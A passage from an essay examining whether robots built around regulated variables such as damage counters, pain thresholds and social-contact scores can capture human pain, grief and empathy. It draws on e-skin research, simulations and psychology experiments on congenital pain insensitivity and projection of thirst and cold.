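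City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes a newer skin that turns pressure into pulses and, when the pressure is intense or lasts too long, triggers a protective movement without waiting for the robot's central processor. Its modules also constantly signal that they are working, according to Koetsier's *Scientists Give Robots Skin With Pain Sensations And Human-Like Reflexes*. If one is cut and its signal stops, the robot can locate the damage, and somebody can replace the patch. The researchers told New Atlas that the skin detects only mechanical stress and does not represent emotional pain. In University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots*, the makers of an earlier skin that learns from contact are just as cautious, calling the word "pain" a shorthand for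 learning from an external stimulus.

In most of these systems, pain is just strong pressure. In *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin*, Fukagawa and Matsumoto (2026) separate pain from strong pressure. They trained a neural network on 300 recordings of a hand touching intact artificial skin to learn what normal contact looks like. The pain score measures how far the current reading departs from this learned pattern, and the damage score measures departures that persist.

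The skin also becomes more sensitive after pain, as a bruise does. Each pain reading moves the pain threshold halfway towards its lowest level, and each calm reading moves it half a per cent of the way towards its highest. By these formulas, three pain readings in a row lower the threshold by 0.0875 from its starting point, and about 125 calm readings bring it back. This short-lived memory affects how the skin treats the next touch. None of the scores so far triggers any movement.

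The detector is still unreliable. When an experimenter touched intact skin hard, once a second, the system reported damage in 72 of 340 readings. With lighter touches it raised no false alarms, but it classified only 68 per cent of readings correctly because it missed so much real damage. It tended to detect longer cuts sooner, but the number of abrasions made no consistent difference, so its readings indicate little about how severe even its own injuries are.

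### A knee that remembers

Much of the protection pain gives comes from its effect on what a person decides to do next. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) simulated this with floor layers, whose work wears out their knees. Each simulated worker divides his time among eight kinds of working day, and the best-paid kind is hard on the knee. The rate of wear varies between workers, and each can learn his own only by wearing his knee. He feels a signal that rises with the load on the knee and the wear already done. He chooses the best-paid mix of days that keeps the total signal he expects to feel below a limit.

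Across 2,000 simulated knees, workers without the signal stayed in the trade to an average age of 55.2. Workers who felt the signal but remembered only the most recent period lasted to 56.2, and those who also remembered earlier periods lasted to 59.6. Workers with the longer memory never went back to heavy work after stopping it. The forgetful workers went back between six and seven times in a career, because their knees stopped hurting once they stopped the heavy work, which made it look harmless.

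Memory does not always help. Maass also simulated a care robot that lifts patients until its safety certificate lapses. The signal alone extended the robot's service from 51 months to 323, but adding memory shortened it by 34 months because this robot could already read the strain of every activity at once.

This system comes closest of all these to the motivational part of pain, because the signal changes which work an agent chooses for the rest of its life. But Maass writes that "nothing affective is implemented", and the memory records only where something hurt and how much.

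### When damage and pain come apart

Suppose a robot has a damage counter that rises with every tear, burn or fracture and falls with repair, and that it judges people's pain by the same measure. The count will roughly match the pain of someone who has just cut a finger, but it won't match the pain of some other people.

| Person | What a damage counter predicts | What the person reports |
|---|---|---|
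| A woman whose back injury healed three years ago | No distress | Severe pain every day |
| A soldier with a shattered leg, an hour after the explosion | Extreme distress | Little or no pain |
| A man with pain asymbolia who has burned his hand | Moderate distress | Pain that does not bother him |

Raja and colleagues write that acute pain usually protects people, but chronic pain can harm them. It can disturb sleep, end a career and cut people off from their friends, long after it has stopped protecting anything. It can also come from the nervous system itself. Craig describes strokes that leave a person with constant burning pain that even morphine cannot reduce. The injury is in the brain, so a robot that checked a painful arm for damage would find healthy skin.

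The counter reads zero for the woman with the bad back. If she tells the robot that her back hurts, its own case suggests that either she has an injury it has failed to find or she is mistaken. The first explanation would lead it to recommend rest, although doctors usually advise people with lasting back pain to keep moving. The second would lead it to disbelieve her, as others have. The IASP's note about respecting reports of pain exists partly because observers can find no injury in cases like hers.

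Cases like the soldier's are common. During the Second World War, the American doctor Henry Beecher asked badly wounded men whether they wanted something for pain, and about three quarters did not. A robot that counts damage would do well here because it would send for a surgeon at once, while one that relied on the soldier's own account might treat someone else first. Counting damage would also work well for people born unable to feel pain, and for people with Charcot joint, who can keep walking on a broken foot because of nerve damage, often from diabetes.

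Fukagawa and Matsumoto's skin would do worse, because it cannot report new damage unless it is also registering pain. A foot without feeling could break and never appear in the robot's records. They added this rule to prevent false alarms from harmless knocks. In one test on skin with a three-centimetre cut, the damage score crossed its threshold first, and the system reported nothing until the pain score had crossed its threshold too.

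Counting damage can also lead a robot to intervene when it shouldn't. Surgery under anaesthetic involves a lot of cutting but no pain, and a vaccination punctures a child's arm. A robot that minimised damage from one moment to the next would try to stop both. One that planned further ahead could learn to allow them, since surgery usually leaves the patient with less damage than he would otherwise have had.

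Pain asymbolia is rarer and more puzzling. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues described six patients who had it after damage to one side of the brain. They could feel a painful stimulus, but they did not pull away from it and had little or no emotional reaction. If a man with this condition burned himself, the counter would correctly register a burn that needs a dressing, but it would be a poor guide to how distressed he was. He would probably not need a robot to sit with him and comfort him.

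Maass built a machine version of asymbolia in a simulated fleet. Each machine has one kind of work it cannot tolerate and is written off after its third incident. Learners with the full system lost 15 per cent of their machines, compared with 55 per cent for those without the damage signal and 53 per cent for those without memory. When Maass kept both but removed the penalty for pain, to reproduce asymbolia, the learners lost 9 per cent, which was not reliably different from 15. They didn't need the penalty because incidents already led to lost work, so they could use the signal as information about where the next incident would come from.

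Berthier's patients also had the information and stood to lose from being hurt, yet they did not protect themselves. In people, then, self-protection seems to depend on minding being hurt, while the machines in this fleet protect themselves by calculation, so the same behaviour can have very different causes.

Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. On one reading, they have the sensory part of pain without the affective part. Colin Klein argued in 2015 that they have lost something more general, which is care for the safety of their bodies. Berthier's patients also did not react to threatening gestures, which fits Klein's view. If he is right, pain matters to people because they already care what happens to their bodies, and fitting a damage sensor to a robot without such care would give it something like asymbolia. Man and Damasio could use this to argue for starting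 with vulnerability and adding the sensor later. They would still have to show that giving a machine a fragile body makes it care about that body.

### Repair and relief

The analogy between detecting damage and bodily pain is strongest just after an injury. Cuts, burns and blows damage both robot and human bodies. Both respond more strongly to a harder blow, can become more sensitive afterwards, and can learn what to avoid. The first remedies for both are to remove the cause, protect the injured part and repair it. A robot that reasoned from its own torn skin would be right to move a hot pan away from a toddler or keep a man from walking on a sprained ankle. It would need to learn how long people take to heal, because a new patch of robot skin can be fitted in minutes, while a broken wrist takes weeks to heal.

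A damage counter passes two of the four tests, presence and remedy, for fresh injuries. It fails presence for chronic pain because it has no reading that could rise and fall with the pain in the woman's back. It does poorly on urgency because a kidney stone can be agonising and do little lasting damage, while an early tumour may not hurt at all. An arm that only withdraws does little better on grain than Block's machine with its recording of "ouch". An agent like Maass's floor layer, whose choices depend on what has hurt before, does clearly better, but it still falls far short of Lewis's Martian.

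The most serious difficulty is that people often want relief from pain when the damage can't be repaired or doesn't need to be. Suppose a robot measures a burn as 0.3 from the set point for an undamaged body, and its reward is the reduction in the square of that distance, multiplied by a coupling weight of 0.5. Cooling the burn in time to bring the distance down to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.025. Giving a painkiller earns nothing, because the burn stays the same size. The same robot has no reason to fetch morphine for a man dying of bone cancer, whose damage will grow whatever anyone does. A child with a grazed knee wants somebody to come because it hurts, even though the graze would heal without them.

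So the unpleasantness of pain, which is much of why pain calls for care, is what these machines capture least. It may also be the part of pain that people share through empathy. *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind* cites a 2004 brain-imaging study by Tania Singer and colleagues, which found that empathy for pain involved its affective components but not its sensory ones. A robot with just touch sensors and thresholds would have only the sensory components.

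A designer could respond by giving the robot a pain variable separate from its damage count, and Fukagawa and Matsumoto have made a start on one. If they set the pain threshold's recovery rate to zero, it would stay low after an injury, and ordinary touches would register as pain even on repaired skin. That would be a reasonable analogue of some chronic pain, but in a working robot it would also be a fault that an engineer would fix. Asada's gate is more promising because it would let the pain signal fall while the damage stayed the same, as a painkiller does. A robot with that gate could learn from its own case that relief and repair are different. But it would have no reason to want relief from the signal without the link that Asada has yet to build.

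## Can a regulated variable stand in for grief?

Grief is the response to losing someone or something important, most often through a death. It can take away a person's appetite and sleep, so it might look like a bodily imbalance. For hunger and injury, a designer has something to measure, such as fuel or damage, but it is much less clear what a robot should measure in a man whose wife has died.

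His grief is about one particular woman. It also depends on his knowing that she will never come back. If she were on a long voyage, he would miss her but would not be in mourning. Her death has changed his plans and his idea of who he is, because he is no longer a husband and has no use for the retirement they had worked out together. There doesn't seem to be any quantity that somebody could top up to end his grief.

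Yearning, an intense desire for the person who has died, is the strongest hint that grief involves something homeostatic. *Desire thinking as a cognitive mechanism of yearning after bereavement* calls it the most common reaction to a loss and notes its similarity to craving. It is also the main symptom of prolonged grief disorder, a disabling condition that about one in 20 bereaved people develop. If people crave the dead somewhat as they crave food, a regulated variable might capture part of grief.

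### Relationships that regulate the body

The best physiological case for this reading comes from Hofer's *Relationships as Regulators* (1984), which describes two kinds of disturbance in bereaved adults. Waves of distress, with tears and agitation, pass within minutes. A background disturbance lasts for weeks or months, during which people sleep badly, lose weight and cannot concentrate.

Infant animals that lose their mothers also protest at first and then slowly decline. Hofer's group separated these two reactions in two-week-old rats, though most researchers had assumed they belonged to a single emotional response. A pup on its own makes ultrasonic cries. The company of a familiar littermate, or even of its anaesthetised mother, stopped the cries but not the slow bodily changes. The researchers could prevent one of these changes without affecting the rest by supplying one thing that the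 mother normally provides. For example, milk kept up the pup's heart rate, and touch kept up its growth hormone. The mother had been helping to regulate the pup's body, so taking her away removed several regulators at once.

Hofer suspects that a close companion does something similar for an adult, though his evidence is indirect. Volunteers who spent days in dark, soundproof rooms had many of the background symptoms of bereavement without having lost anyone. In one study, they lost an average of two kilograms in three days despite having plenty of good food. Other volunteers lived alone under lights on a 24-hour timer, with bells to signal when staff would collect their urine samples. When the bells stopped, their body clocks drifted to a day of about 25 hours, despite the lights. Later research has given light a bigger role in setting the body clock than this result suggests. Still, a man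 who has eaten with his wife at seven for forty years also loses that regular mealtime when she dies.

A machine could have a counterpart to this. If a robot relied on a partner to plan its charging and keep it out of the sun, it would run badly without that partner, and a replacement partner would fix the problem.

Hofer does not claim that lost regulators explain all of grief. He describes two people who grew up together, now live hundreds of miles apart and seldom meet. One learns by telephone that the other has died. The death does not change the survivor's daily company or routine, and Hofer wonders whether the waves of distress would be just as strong while the background disturbance was much milder. He knew of no study that had tested this. He attributes the waves to expectations. The survivor keeps anticipating what the other would say, and each time realises that he will never hear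 it.

### A set point for company

In 2019, the neuroscientists Gillian Matthews and Kay Tye proposed that animals regulate social contact much as they regulate food. According to *Individual differences in social homeostasis*, their model has a detector that senses contact, a control centre that compares it with a set point, and an effector that prompts a response, such as seeking company. Severe or lasting isolation could change the set point. The same article applies the model to grief and suggests that a rise in the hormone oxytocin in some grieving people is the body's attempt to compensate for lost contact. *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis* adds that people can also make up for a lack of contact internally, for instance by remembering someone they are attached to.

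Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found neurons in the hypothalamus that become active when a mouse is isolated, and others that become active when it has company again. In *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*, mice that had spent a short time alone sought a lot of contact at first and then less, much as a hungry animal slows down during a meal. Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, propose that instead of a single target there is a range within which social life can vary without triggering demanding corrections. An animal's past experience helps to set the limits of that range.

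These mice lacked company, and company satisfied them. That is a good model of loneliness, which *Interactions between the κ opioid system, corticotropin-releasing hormone and oxytocin* defines as distress at a gap between the social relations a person wants and those she has. The review distinguishes loneliness from grief. It describes the bond between partners as a strong preference for one individual, who also helps control the other's stress.

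### A day alone and a day without food

The most direct comparison of social need with hunger in people is an experiment by Tomova and colleagues (2020), *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*. They recruited 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, none of whom lived alone or was especially lonely. Participants had three evening brain scans on different days. Before one scan, they spent ten hours alone in a room with food, puzzles and simple games, but no phone, email or fiction. Before another, they fasted for ten hours, drinking only water. The third scan followed an ordinary day.

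After ten hours of isolation, 36 of the 40 participants felt lonelier than when they started. The group's craving for company averaged 66 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 80 for food after the fast.

Participants in the scanner looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, for comparison, flowers. Tomova and colleagues focused mainly on a small part of the midbrain that has many dopamine-releasing neurons and responds when people crave food or drugs. They identified it both by its anatomy and by finding the spots that reacted most to reward and novelty.

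| Brain region | Response to food pictures after fasting, compared with after isolation | Response to social pictures after isolation, compared with after fasting |
|---|---|---|
| Midbrain, identified by anatomy | Stronger | No clear difference |
| Midbrain, identified by response to reward and novelty | Stronger | Stronger |
| Nucleus accumbens | Stronger | No clear difference |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Stronger | No clear difference |
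| Caudate nucleus | No clear difference | Stronger |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | No clear difference | Stronger |

The cravings for food and company overlap in the midbrain, at least on one way of drawing its borders, and differ nearly everywhere else. The overlap is modest. The researchers trained a program to distinguish food from flowers using a fasting person's midbrain activity, then tested it on social pictures and flowers. After isolation, it was right 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did about as well after an ordinary day, at 53.4 per cent. Going without food or company didn't reliably raise the midbrain's response to whichever was missing. Instead, the response to the one people still had tended to fall, which suggests that deprivation narrows what people want. In a later experiment, reported in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During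 Acute Social Isolation*, going without food affected hunger almost twice as strongly as isolation affected loneliness.

The 2020 experiment is reasonable evidence that wanting company is a little like wanting food, but it did not involve longing for one person who could not return, as grief does. The social pictures were stock photographs of strangers, with captions in the participant's own words. Participants knew when their isolation would end, and they all expected to see somebody at home afterwards.

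*The nature of grief* (Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco, 2024) describes an earlier study in which O'Connor and colleagues scanned 23 bereaved women while showing them reminders of their loss. Only the 11 with a severe and lasting form of grief showed activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, which the researchers interpreted as yearning. Nobody has replicated the result. If it holds up, it suggests that this kind of craving is part of severe, lasting grief and not of grief in general.

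### Learning that someone is gone

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), drawing on the death of her own mother, that emotions are judgements about the value of things we do not fully control. In her view, grief is the full recognition that someone central to one's life is gone, not a later effect of that recognition. If she is right, a robot with any number of low readings would have nothing like grief unless it could also grasp that somebody had died and that this mattered.

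Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco explain why this recognition takes so long. The widower can accept in a second that his wife is dead and still put out two cups in the morning. He built his habits and plans around her, and even the rooms of his house still look like places where she might be. Through grieving, he gradually adjusts the rest of his life to a fact he already knows. They borrow a comparison from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought it would be as odd to speak of feeling deep grief for one second as of playing chess for one second.

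In *Grieving as a Form of Learning*, O'Connor and Seeley (2021) put a similar idea in terms of memory. People know in a general way that those they are attached to will always be there, which conflicts with their memory of the death. This conflict may explain why grieving takes time, because the widower learned to expect his wife over thousands of ordinary days and only one event contradicts that expectation. In an interview with Sutton (2022), *You can't really study grief without studying love*, O'Connor says bereaved people have to learn to live while "carrying the absence of their one-and-only".

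Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco think this puts too much of the process inside the head. People also grieve with the help of friends, rituals and work, and a widow may have lost the person she would have turned to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when restrictions kept many people from deathbeds and from ordinary social life afterwards, more bereaved people described grief that felt frozen.

Both accounts reverse the usual direction of homeostasis. A thermostat warms the room until it matches the setting, but the widower cannot bring his wife back to match his many expectations, so they have to change. This doesn't refute Hofer, since lost regulators may well account for the bad sleep and missed meals, while the waves of distress come from expectations.

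### A robot that needs to relate

The nearest thing to a machine variable for attachment is probably the one in Ogino, Nishikawa and Asada (2013), in *A motivation model for interaction between parent and child*. Their artificial baby has a need for "relatedness", a score that rises when it shares emotions with a partner and otherwise fades. With the values they chose, the rule is

R(t) = 0.994 × R(t − 1) + 0.025 × S(t)

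where R is relatedness and S is how similar the two partners' emotions are. Each partner's emotion consists of two numbers, one for arousal and one for pleasure. To get S, the program multiplies the two arousal numbers together, does the same for pleasure, and adds the results. If both partners are at 0.5 on both, S is 0.5.

Relatedness makes the baby happier. It also determines how much of the partner's emotion the baby catches, and it grows as the two become close. A robot built this way would catch very little of the sadness of a widower it had just met.

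Ogino and colleagues tested the model with a version of the still-face experiment, in which a parent plays with a baby and then suddenly stops responding and keeps a blank face. Real babies try to regain the parent's attention. An experimenter played with the virtual baby through a laptop camera for two minutes, kept a blank face for two, and then resumed playing. Relatedness reached its maximum of 1.0 after 118 seconds, dropped to 0.33 and then recovered. During the blank phase, the baby's arousal rose, its pleasure fell, and it became more likely to wave its arms for attention.

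The relatedness score measures more than whether someone is present. In simulations with two agents, a parent and a baby, the baby's score levelled off at about 0.2 when the researchers held the parent's at zero. It also stayed low when the parent expressed emotions at random.

But if the partner stays blank for good, the baby's distress fades. The model calculates stress by multiplying relatedness by a factor that equals 1 when the two share no emotion and shrinks as they share more. When the partner goes blank, stress therefore jumps to the level of relatedness and then falls with it, halving about every 50 seconds. After ten minutes, relatedness would be about 0.0002 and the baby would have almost no stress. Hunger generally grows as a person goes without food, whereas this baby calms down because its bond is disappearing. Ogino and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out long-term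 relationships.

### Changing the companion

Suppose a robot has a contact score with a set point of 1.0, and the score falls to 0.3 when its companion goes away. If drive is the square of the shortfall, it is now 0.49. A stranger arrives, is good company, and brings the score back to 1.0. Drive returns to zero, the robot receives a reward of 0.49, and its distress is over. The equation in Ogino and colleagues' model doesn't include the partner's identity, so a stranger could restore the baby's relatedness too. If the stranger's emotions matched the baby's with a similarity of 0.5 throughout, relatedness would climb from 0.3 to 1.0 in about 36 seconds.

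Suppose a neighbour starts having dinner with the widower every evening. The widower may well become less lonely and eat better, but he can still be unable to take his wife's coat off its hook. He might even remarry happily and go on grieving for her. A substitute would have worked for hunger, because stew will satisfy a hungry man who can't have soup.

A robot that judged his distress by its own contact score would detect none once the neighbour's visits began. It would wrongly count this as success, like the care robot that had no attachment variable. Its remedy would be company, which helps with only part of the problem.

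The score also fails the test of presence. A woman whose husband is at sea for six months could have the same low score as a widow, and the person in Hofer's example, who hears of a death by telephone, has the same score before and after the call. The score doesn't track urgency either. It drifts up and down with the amount of contact, whereas a widower who has been fine for weeks can find an old birthday card and be unable to speak.

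Human attachments are partly replaceable too. A young child who loses a parent can become deeply attached to another caregiver, and some people do feel better when they get a new dog. But a contact score would be a good analogue only if restoring the amount of contact were enough. Hofer's rats suggest that even the replaceable parts of a bond may need different replacements. A littermate stopped the pups' cries but had no effect on their bodily decline. New company could easily do the reverse for a bereaved adult, restoring regular meals and sleep while the waves of distress continue.

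### What a closer analogue would need

The simplest improvement would be a separate variable for each person the robot knows. Yoshida's simulated robot already has two nutrients, and in some versions a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If the variables for people worked the same way, a stranger's visits would not restore the missing companion's variable. The robot would then pass the substitution test, but the mechanism would still be ordinary homeostasis.

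It would not explain why that companion was irreplaceable. The body's chemistry prevents one nutrient from replacing another, but here a designer would simply have ruled out the exchange. Tying the robot's functioning to one person's habits would give it a better reason to refuse a replacement, though only up to a point. If the widower's wife had a twin sister with the same face, voice and habits, he would not accept her as a substitute. The twin would satisfy a variable that depends on those features. To tell the difference, the robot would have to remember which woman it had shared its past with and value that woman in particular.

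Permanent loss is a bigger problem. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing and grid worlds, the death of one agent ended the episode for both, so no agent outlived its partner. If the survivor had carried on, the formula for coupled drive could have rewarded it for its partner's death. If the partner's drive were 0.64 just before it died and the coupling weight were 0.5, the partner would add 0.32 to the survivor's drive. If a dead agent has no drive, this amount would disappear, and the survivor would receive a reward of 0.32.

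A designer could avoid this by keeping the lost partner's variable at a fixed distance from its set point, say 0.7. Reward is the fall in drive, and no action can now reduce this deviation, so the robot has nothing to do about the loss. But the loss can still lower the reward for meeting other needs. Suppose drive is the straight-line distance between the robot's current state and its ideal one, and the robot is also 0.3 short of food. Before the loss, a meal that made up the whole shortage would have earned a reward of 0.3. Now it cuts the distance only from 0.76 to 0.70 and earns 0.06, about a fifth as much. The robot looks quite like a widower who has stopped cooking, which supports the homeostatic reading.

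Unlike the widower, this robot would never get better unless its set point came down, which would amount to needing the lost person less. A robot that reasoned from that experience, and had not learned about mourning from people's own accounts, might advise the widower to forget his wife. Many bereaved people don't want to forget the person they lost. Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco describe growing research on "continuing bonds", a lasting sense of connection with the dead that can help people through grief, although some bonds prolong it.

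A third approach is to model the learning itself. *Adapting to loss* does this with reinforcement learning and memory replay, in which an agent revisits past experiences and learns from them again. It suggests that grief, though painful, may help an agent collect more reward in the long run. To see why replay could help, take a made-up example in which an agent expects its companion in many separate situations, and each disappointment weakens the expectation for that situation by a tenth. After seven disappointments, the expectation has fallen by about half. That takes a week for breakfast but seven years for a birthday, unless the agent also learns by replaying past birthdays. Such an agent would have something resembling waves of grief, because each reminder would bring up an expectation it had not yet unlearned.

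This can also be described as homeostasis, with the gap between expectation and experience as a regulated variable whose set point is zero, but that description fails the test of grain because a wrong weather forecast produces such a gap too. The remedy also differs from the one for hunger. A hungry agent needs food, and expecting less food will not keep it alive, whereas the gap left by a death closes only as the agent stops expecting the person. This analogue of grief would depend mostly on memory and prediction, which don't require a battery that runs down or a body that can be damaged.

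Man and Damasio could reply that a disappointed expectation is only a surprise unless something was at stake, and that bodily needs put something at stake in the first place. This plausibly explains how attachment begins, since babies depend on the people who feed them and keep them warm, but it is less convincing about what attachment becomes. Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco point out that grief can include concern for the dead person and for what they have lost. A mother whose son dies at nineteen grieves for the life he will not have, and even a complete measure of her own needs would not include that concern.

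## Do people need to have felt a state to care about it in others?

People often care about things that have never happened to them. A mother may grieve for the life her son will not have, male obstetricians look after women in labour, and healthy young nurses look after the dying. But widows join groups for widows because they expect other widows to understand them best. Man, Damasio and Asada partly share that expectation when they propose giving a robot needs or pain of its own. Psychologists have tested the idea on people who lack a state entirely, people who are in it now, and people who went through it and recovered.

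### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a very rare condition, are born with faulty nerve fibres and feel no pain, however badly they hurt themselves. For *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the Paris neurologist Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues tested twelve people with the condition. None grimaced or pulled away when exposed to long pinpricks, hard pinches or temperatures of 0 and 50 °C. If people recognise pain only by replaying their own, these patients should have been poor at recognising it in others.

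Patients who don't feel pain normally were mostly good at judging it in others. *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006) describes a task in which they read about situations, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt someone else. Their ratings matched those of people who feel pain normally, and they were about as ready to see pain in a face.

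The two groups differed when they watched clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from a bar. The clips included no pained faces or cries, so viewers had to judge from the accident itself. The patients gave lower ratings than the comparison group, disagreed more among themselves and had weaker emotional reactions.

A likely reason is that anyone who grows up among other people hears that dentists' drills hurt, but not how much a particular fall on a treadmill hurts. A viewer has to estimate that pain, which is easier for someone who remembers how other falls felt. The patients could therefore detect pain and judge its urgency from signs they had learned, but they tended to underestimate it without those signs. A nurse with the same condition might judge pain well in a patient who winces but underestimate it in one who can't move his face or prefers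 not to complain.

Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about how readily they share other people's feelings gave higher pain ratings for both faces and accidents. The comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and his colleagues suggest that strong empathy can make up for never having felt pain. That is plausible, but twelve patients are too few to show how strong the link is. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.7 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

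According to *Pain suffering and the self*, people born without a limb respond emotionally to pictures of injuries to the body part they never had, and seem to understand the pain by inference. So in people, at least, concern for an injury doesn't require having had it, or even having had that part of the body.

### Shared activity in the brain

Brain imaging has done much to support the idea that people understand pain by replaying it. In Tania Singer and colleagues' 2004 experiment, women in a scanner either received a painful shock or saw a signal that their partner, in the same room, was getting one. Two regions, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, responded in both cases. They responded more strongly to the partner's pain in women with higher empathy scores. Ochsner (2008) lists similar results with pinpricks and painful heat. In the Association for Psychological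 Science's *‘I Feel Your Pain’*, the neuroscientist Christian Keysers takes such findings to mean that observers activate their own emotions and sensations "as if we felt the same".

Danziger and two other colleagues then scanned 13 people with congenital insensitivity to pain and 13 without it. The participants looked at images such as a finger caught in a pair of shears and a man's face screwed up in pain. "We were expecting a huge difference between the two groups," Danziger says in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*. Instead, the anterior insula and the nearby mid-cingulate cortex responded in both groups. The patients had never felt pain, so these regions could not have been replaying it.

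Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, reports the team's alternative explanation that the brain activity reflects how unpleasant the scene is. The same regions respond to social exclusion and grief, so the patients may have drawn on emotional pain to understand physical pain.

The two groups still differed. In the comparison group, more activity in the insula and mid-cingulate went with more bodily arousal, but in the patients it did not. The more empathic patients showed more activity along the midline of the brain, in regions that people use to take another's perspective, while the comparison group's empathy scores were largely unrelated to activity there. Danziger told Science News that the patients' empathy was "far from automatic".

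Two other findings make it risky to treat activity in these regions as a sign of pain. In an experiment quoted in NOI Group's *hard to ignore*, researchers applied pressure that would normally be painful to two people who cannot feel pain, and found normal activity throughout the network that usually responds to it. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain and still found pain distressing. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that these regions instead signal that something important is happening.

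In 2016, Anjali Krishnan and colleagues trained one program to predict from patterns of brain activity how intense a person's own pain was, and another to predict how intense the pain shown in a picture was. Each worked well on its own task but did no better than chance on the other. This suggests that felt and observed pain activate some of the same brain regions, but in different patterns.

The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments that change people's own pain. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave a placebo to some of 102 volunteers, who believed it was a painkiller. The placebo reduced their own pain, their empathy for someone else receiving shocks, and activity in the insula and mid-cingulate. In a second experiment with 50 people, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reversed the placebo's effects on both pain and empathy. A study of hypnosis against pain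 found a similar reduction in brain responses to other people's pain.

*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* describes an experiment in which researchers rubbed a placebo gel on the right hands of 45 people, which dulled pain in that hand. Pictures of injured right hands then seemed just as painful to the participants as pictures of injured left hands. This counts against the idea that observers copy the exact sensation, hand for hand. It bears less on Rütgen's result, because a general drop in empathy would have affected responses to both hands equally, and the comparison would have missed it.

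The placebo and insensitivity findings are compatible. People who can feel pain seem to use some of the same mechanisms to feel it and to respond to it in others, but people who cannot feel pain seem to respond by other means. Asada's robot would need a mirror system for pain only if it had no other way to respond to pain in others.

Seeing another person's pain can also change how people feel their own. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* describes an experiment in which people who watched an actor receive painful heat found the heat applied to them more intense and more unpleasant. The effect was stronger in those who had a positive attitude towards him. In the terms of the machine proposals, people's coupling weights depend on their attitude towards the person they are watching.

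### Cold, thirst and political opponents

If sharing a state were enough to make people appreciate it in others, someone who is freezing should appreciate anyone else's cold. In 2003, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein found that thirsty people tend to see thirst in others. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth tested the limits of this effect in *More Than Skin Deep*, and they describe the experiments in detail in *The Jury Expert*.

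In January 2011, researchers approached 60 students at a campus bus stop, where the temperature averaged −14 °C, and 60 in a nearby library. Each student read about a hiker lost in winter without food, water or extra clothes. The hiker was randomly described as either a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights or a right-wing Republican who opposed them. Students then rated how cold the hiker felt and said whether they shared the hiker's politics. In a second experiment, 141 students ate salty snacks, with or without water, before reading the same story. The table gives their average ratings of the hiker's cold or thirst on a scale from 0 to 10.

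| Participant's own state | Hiker with similar politics | Hiker with opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, at the bus stop | 7.81 | 5.76 |
| Warm, in the library | 5.50 | 5.67 |
| Thirsty | 7.46 | 5.71 |
| Not thirsty | 5.43 | 5.42 |

Being cold raised the rating of a like-minded hiker by about 1.4 standard deviations, and being thirsty raised it by about 1.2. Both effects are very large for social psychology. For an opponent, the same states made almost no difference (0.05 and 0.14).

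The warm students rated both hikers about equally cold. The cold students rated the hiker who shared their politics two points colder than the political opponent, although both hikers were lost in the same weather. Sharing the hikers' state therefore introduced a bias that the warm students did not show.

The students' own discomfort also changed what they thought the hiker needed. Among students judging an ally, 81 per cent of those at the bus stop thought the hiker would most regret not packing extra clothes, compared with 37 per cent in the library. In the other experiment, 54 per cent of the thirsty students chose water, compared with 13 per cent of those who had drunk some. So a rescuer who could carry only one thing would have chosen it partly according to his own discomfort.

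O'Brien and Ellsworth also asked 62 students, before or after lunch, how much of a university's budget should go on good food. For their own university, hungry students said 19 per cent and those who had eaten said 11 per cent. For a rival university, hungry and fed students both said about 11 per cent. Each group had only about 15 people, and the students gave up nothing by naming a percentage. But this is the closest the experiments come to measuring willingness to help.

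Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found much the same with thirst in two further studies. People projected their thirst more when they felt similar to the other person, but this effect disappeared once they had drunk something. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine's past shortages will make it sensitive to other people's.

A robot need not copy these habits. In Yoshida and Man's formula for coupled drive, the estimate of a partner's distress doesn't depend on how hungry the agent is, and the coupling weight can be the same for everyone. Their self-decoder has the opposite fault, because it projects the agent's own case onto any partner. The students were wrong to let politics affect their view of thirst, since Republicans and Democrats dehydrate the same way. But a robot would sometimes be right not to project its own case onto a person,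 because the two differ in ways that affect what each needs.

### Having been through it

*Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) begins with evidence that people sympathize more with others when they have been through the same hardship. In earlier studies, people who had suffered from acne felt more for a teenager who had it, and survivors of childhood abuse were more likely to say they would step in if they saw an adult abusing a child. Ruttan and her colleagues suspected that this sympathy would not extend to people who fail to cope.

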